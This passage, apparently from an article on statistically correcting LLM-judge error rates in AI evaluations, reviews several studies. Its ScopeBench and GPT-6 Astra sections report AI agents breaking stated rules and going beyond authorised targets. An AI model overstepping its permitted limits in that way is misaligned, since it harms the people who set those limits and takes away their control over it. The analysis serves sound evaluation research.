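| GigaChat 20B | 31% | 79.0% (51.6% to 100%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 52.4% (34.4% to 100%) |
| EuroLLM 9B | 21% | 52.1% (33.0% to 100%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 21.4% (11.0% to 42.4%) |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 8% | 15.1% (3.9% to 33.6%) |

Einwiller and colleagues resampled the models' answers and the labelled answers together, so the intervals include the uncertainty about the panel, most of which is about its sensitivity. EuroLLM's interval corresponds to a sensitivity of about 21% to 58%. If sensitivity were 21%, a raw rate of 21% would mean that nearly every answer was authoritarian.

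Einwiller and colleagues consider the panel good enough, which seems generous. The estimated rates are very uncertain, but the ranking of the models is more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, because an error in the panel's sensitivity shifts every model's estimate in the same direction. Requiring a unanimous verdict keeps false alarms low, which is useful when failures are rare. In this study, authoritarian answers were common enough that misses mattered more, so a majority vote might have worked better.

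The benchmark also includes 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues, where corrected rates were much lower, from about 1% to 7.7%. The judge for these tasks was a single model, fine-tuned on 80% of 296 labelled responses, which left about 59 for measuring its errors. Even a judge that raised no false alarms on 59 acceptable responses could have a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is higher than most of the rates it would be used to estimate.

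### One false alarm in 40 film titles

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended products missing from a catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and one person labelled 201 recommendations. For toys on Amazon, raw failure rates ranged from 49.3% to 61.0%, and corrected rates from 44.4% to 65.4%. For films, raw rates ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

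The published results suggest that the negative rates come from the judge's false alarms. The judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 film titles that were in the catalogue, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and the correction makes any raw rate below 2.5% negative, whatever the sensitivity. Ravikumar instead blames having only three labelled titles that were missing from the catalogue, all of which the judge caught. He calls this a problem with specificity because he counts a title in the catalogue as positive. With failures as positive, those three titles determine sensitivity.

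One error in 40 gives a very rough estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate, 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 13%. That estimate is too high for at least one model, Llama 3.3. The judge flagged only 0.6% of that model's nearly 3,000 film titles, so its false-alarm rate on them can hardly exceed 0.6%. Labelling several hundred more titles from the catalogue would have helped, but labelling more missing titles would not have solved the problem.

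The toy results are usable but imprecise. The judge caught 33 of 41 toys missing from the catalogue and wrongly flagged 9 of 37 that were in it, so J was 0.56. Its errors nearly cancelled, so the correction hardly changed the average across the four models. Dividing by J always widens the gaps between models, and here the gap between the best and worst grew from 12 points to 21. With so few labels, each corrected rate has an interval of about ± 16 points. Ravikumar sensibly kept the raw rates as his main results. He also used the human labels, weighted to match the full set of recommendations, to estimate an overall failure rate for each catalogue: 51.1% for toys (interval 41.5% to 60.7%) and 1.2% for films (interval 0.6% to 7.2%).

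*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of overlapping peer reviews, had more balanced labels. Its classifier recognised 87.1% of 70 similar pairs of review comments and correctly rejected 96.8% of 94 dissimilar ones. Correcting for these error rates lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged. One more or one fewer false alarm among the 94 would change the corrected 2.1% to 0.9% or 3.4%, and the corrected 20% to 19% or 21%. The same labels can therefore give a useful estimate of a common outcome but a poor estimate of a rare one.

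### Two specificities for one judge

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do. It gave eight models 30 hacking tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated rule, such as not changing who owns a support ticket, so every completed task was a proven violation. For the other runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read the record of the agent's actions and judged whether any of them broke the rule. The 1,440 runs included 227 proven violations, and the judge reported 331 more.

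Caldwell and colleagues measured the judge's errors twice. On 100 earlier runs labelled by five people, its specificity was only 65.4% (17 of 26). Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of the five people had also considered violations. The second time, an expert labelled 100 of the study's own runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations among the passed runs.

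Caldwell and colleagues weighted the sampled runs to match the 331 that the judge had flagged and the 882 it had passed, and estimated a specificity of 90.5%. Counting directly from the sample would give 50/64, or 78%, which is too low because of verification bias.

| Model | Raw violation rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 61.9% (47.0% to 76.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 57.2% | 52.7% (39.0% to 65.8%) |
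| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.0% | 22.6% (9.2% to 36.8%) |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 13.3% | 4.4% (0.6% to 13.3%) |

If Caldwell and colleagues had used 65.4% instead, the judge's part of the estimate would have been negative for six of the eight models. With 90.5%, it was negative only for Trinity, because the judge flagged 9.3% of the Trinity runs it read, slightly less than its false-alarm rate of 9.5%. They replaced the negative value with zero, which left the 4.4% of runs with proven violations. Because the automatic check had found those violations without the judge, Trinity's corrected rate could not fall below 4.4%.

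The judge's sensitivity could be lower than the reported 100%. The audit found no misses in 50 passed runs, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of 6%, or about 53 of the 882 passed runs. Sensitivity would then be about 82%, and the overall violation rate would be almost four percentage points higher. The audit also covered only about 12 runs per model, too few to show whether the judge makes more errors on some models than on others.

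### Validation labels under weighted sampling

Social media companies often want to know what share of views, not posts, goes to harmful content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates this every day. Its system is more likely to sample posts with many views or high risk scores. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system weights each one to correct for the uneven sampling, so that every view counts equally.

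The judge's error rates need the same weights. Suppose popular posts make up 10% of posts but receive half of all views. The judge wrongly flags 0.9% of acceptable popular posts and 0.1% of other acceptable posts, so its false-alarm rate is 0.18% per post but 0.5% per view. If 1% of views go to violations and the judge catches 90% of them, the raw rate is 1.40%. Correcting it with the per-view false-alarm rate recovers the true 1.00%, but correcting it with the per-post rate gives 1.35%. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose their validation posts at random from the daily sample and weight them in the same way.

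The police study has a milder version of this problem. Relins and Birks reviewed every selected segment for all four indicators. Of the 131 segments in which the model had found no mental ill health, only about 40 came from the group with no sign of any difficulty. The others were sampled because the model had found another difficulty, such as drug use. People with one difficulty are more likely to have another, so the five misses in these 131 segments probably overstate the miss rate. Those misses add at least 80 incidents to the corrected total, or 2.7 of the 22.9 percentage points.

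Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. This avoids adding noise when the bias is small. But when violations are very rare, showing that the false-alarm rate is below this threshold takes tens of thousands of labels. Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how often the rule works.

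An evaluator who changes the judge's model or prompt also has to rescore the old labelled responses, because the judge's error rates may have changed. On one Pinterest policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false-alarm rate was 6 points higher. Rewording the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 prompts given to the same judge.

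### When the judge flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* describes an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus 1, so the corrected rate cannot be above zero.

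The paper concludes that when a check flags nothing, we learn nothing about the true rate. That is right for the ordering agent's check because it caught none of the 23 defects. Its sensitivity, and therefore J, may be zero, in which case it would report the same rate however many defects there were. Zero flags are informative when the judge is known to be sensitive enough. If a judge with a known sensitivity of 85% flags none of 100 responses, the apparent rate is probably below 3%, so the true rate is probably below about 3.5%.

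A language model judged these conversations, but the check didn't use its scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check failed none of them. The developers could treat these notes as verdicts and measure their error rates.

Many of the judge's notes are probably false alarms. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Together they flagged 16, or 20%, while the judge wrote notes on 57%. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, about two-thirds of the judge's notes are on conversations where neither reader saw a defect. The readers' rates, 19% and 11%, also differ enough that the choice of reader would greatly affect any corrected rate.

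### Labels that answer a different question

The reference labels must also measure what the evaluator wants to know. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges looked for any factual error in an answer, but the reference label recorded only whether the answer repeated one planted falsehood. A human check of 25 apparent false alarms confirmed none of them. Twenty-two were real errors of another kind, two were mistakes in the reference labels, and one was unclear. Correcting the judge with those labels would have subtracted real errors from the failure rate.

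For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. They saw neither verdict, and they reversed 18 of the human labels. This check is useful but one-sided, because it can only remove errors from the judge's record. Relabelling a random sample of the cases where the judge and the human agreed would show how often both were wrong.

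A published error rate may not measure what its name suggests. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its safety judge. It divides both error counts by all 270 labelled responses, rather than dividing false positives by the number of acceptable responses and false negatives by the number of harmful ones. The published precision implies that the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of acceptable responses and missed about 13% of harmful ones. If the judge flagged 20% of another model's responses, correcting with these rates would give a harm rate of 9%, while correcting with the published ones would give 19%. The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some harmful responses. But when the two error rates are equal, the judge overstates any true rate below 50%.

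### What AI laboratories report

Developers of AI models publish some information about their judges' errors, but the harm rates they report are usually uncorrected. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may lack precision but doesn't give a corrected rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry group, gives overall error rates. It also grades each system against a fixed reference, which partly cancels errors that the evaluators make equally often on the system and the reference.

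Small differences between models are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic described its Mythos 5.1 model as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes a separate judge model scoring about 2,300 simulated sessions per model on roughly 30 dimensions. Readers would need the judge's error rates on both models to know whether the regression is real.

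Published rates can also change without any change in the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours of launch, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. These revisions are larger than many differences that developers report as progress.

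OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that in one test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. The statement includes neither an interval nor an error rate for the grading. If the same judge graded both models, its specificity is probably high, because it raised no false alarms on Astra. To flag 48% of Sol's runs without many false alarms, it must also have a sensitivity of at least about 48% on that model. At that sensitivity, if each model had 100 runs, for example, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 6%, or higher if its violations are harder to detect than Sol's. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".
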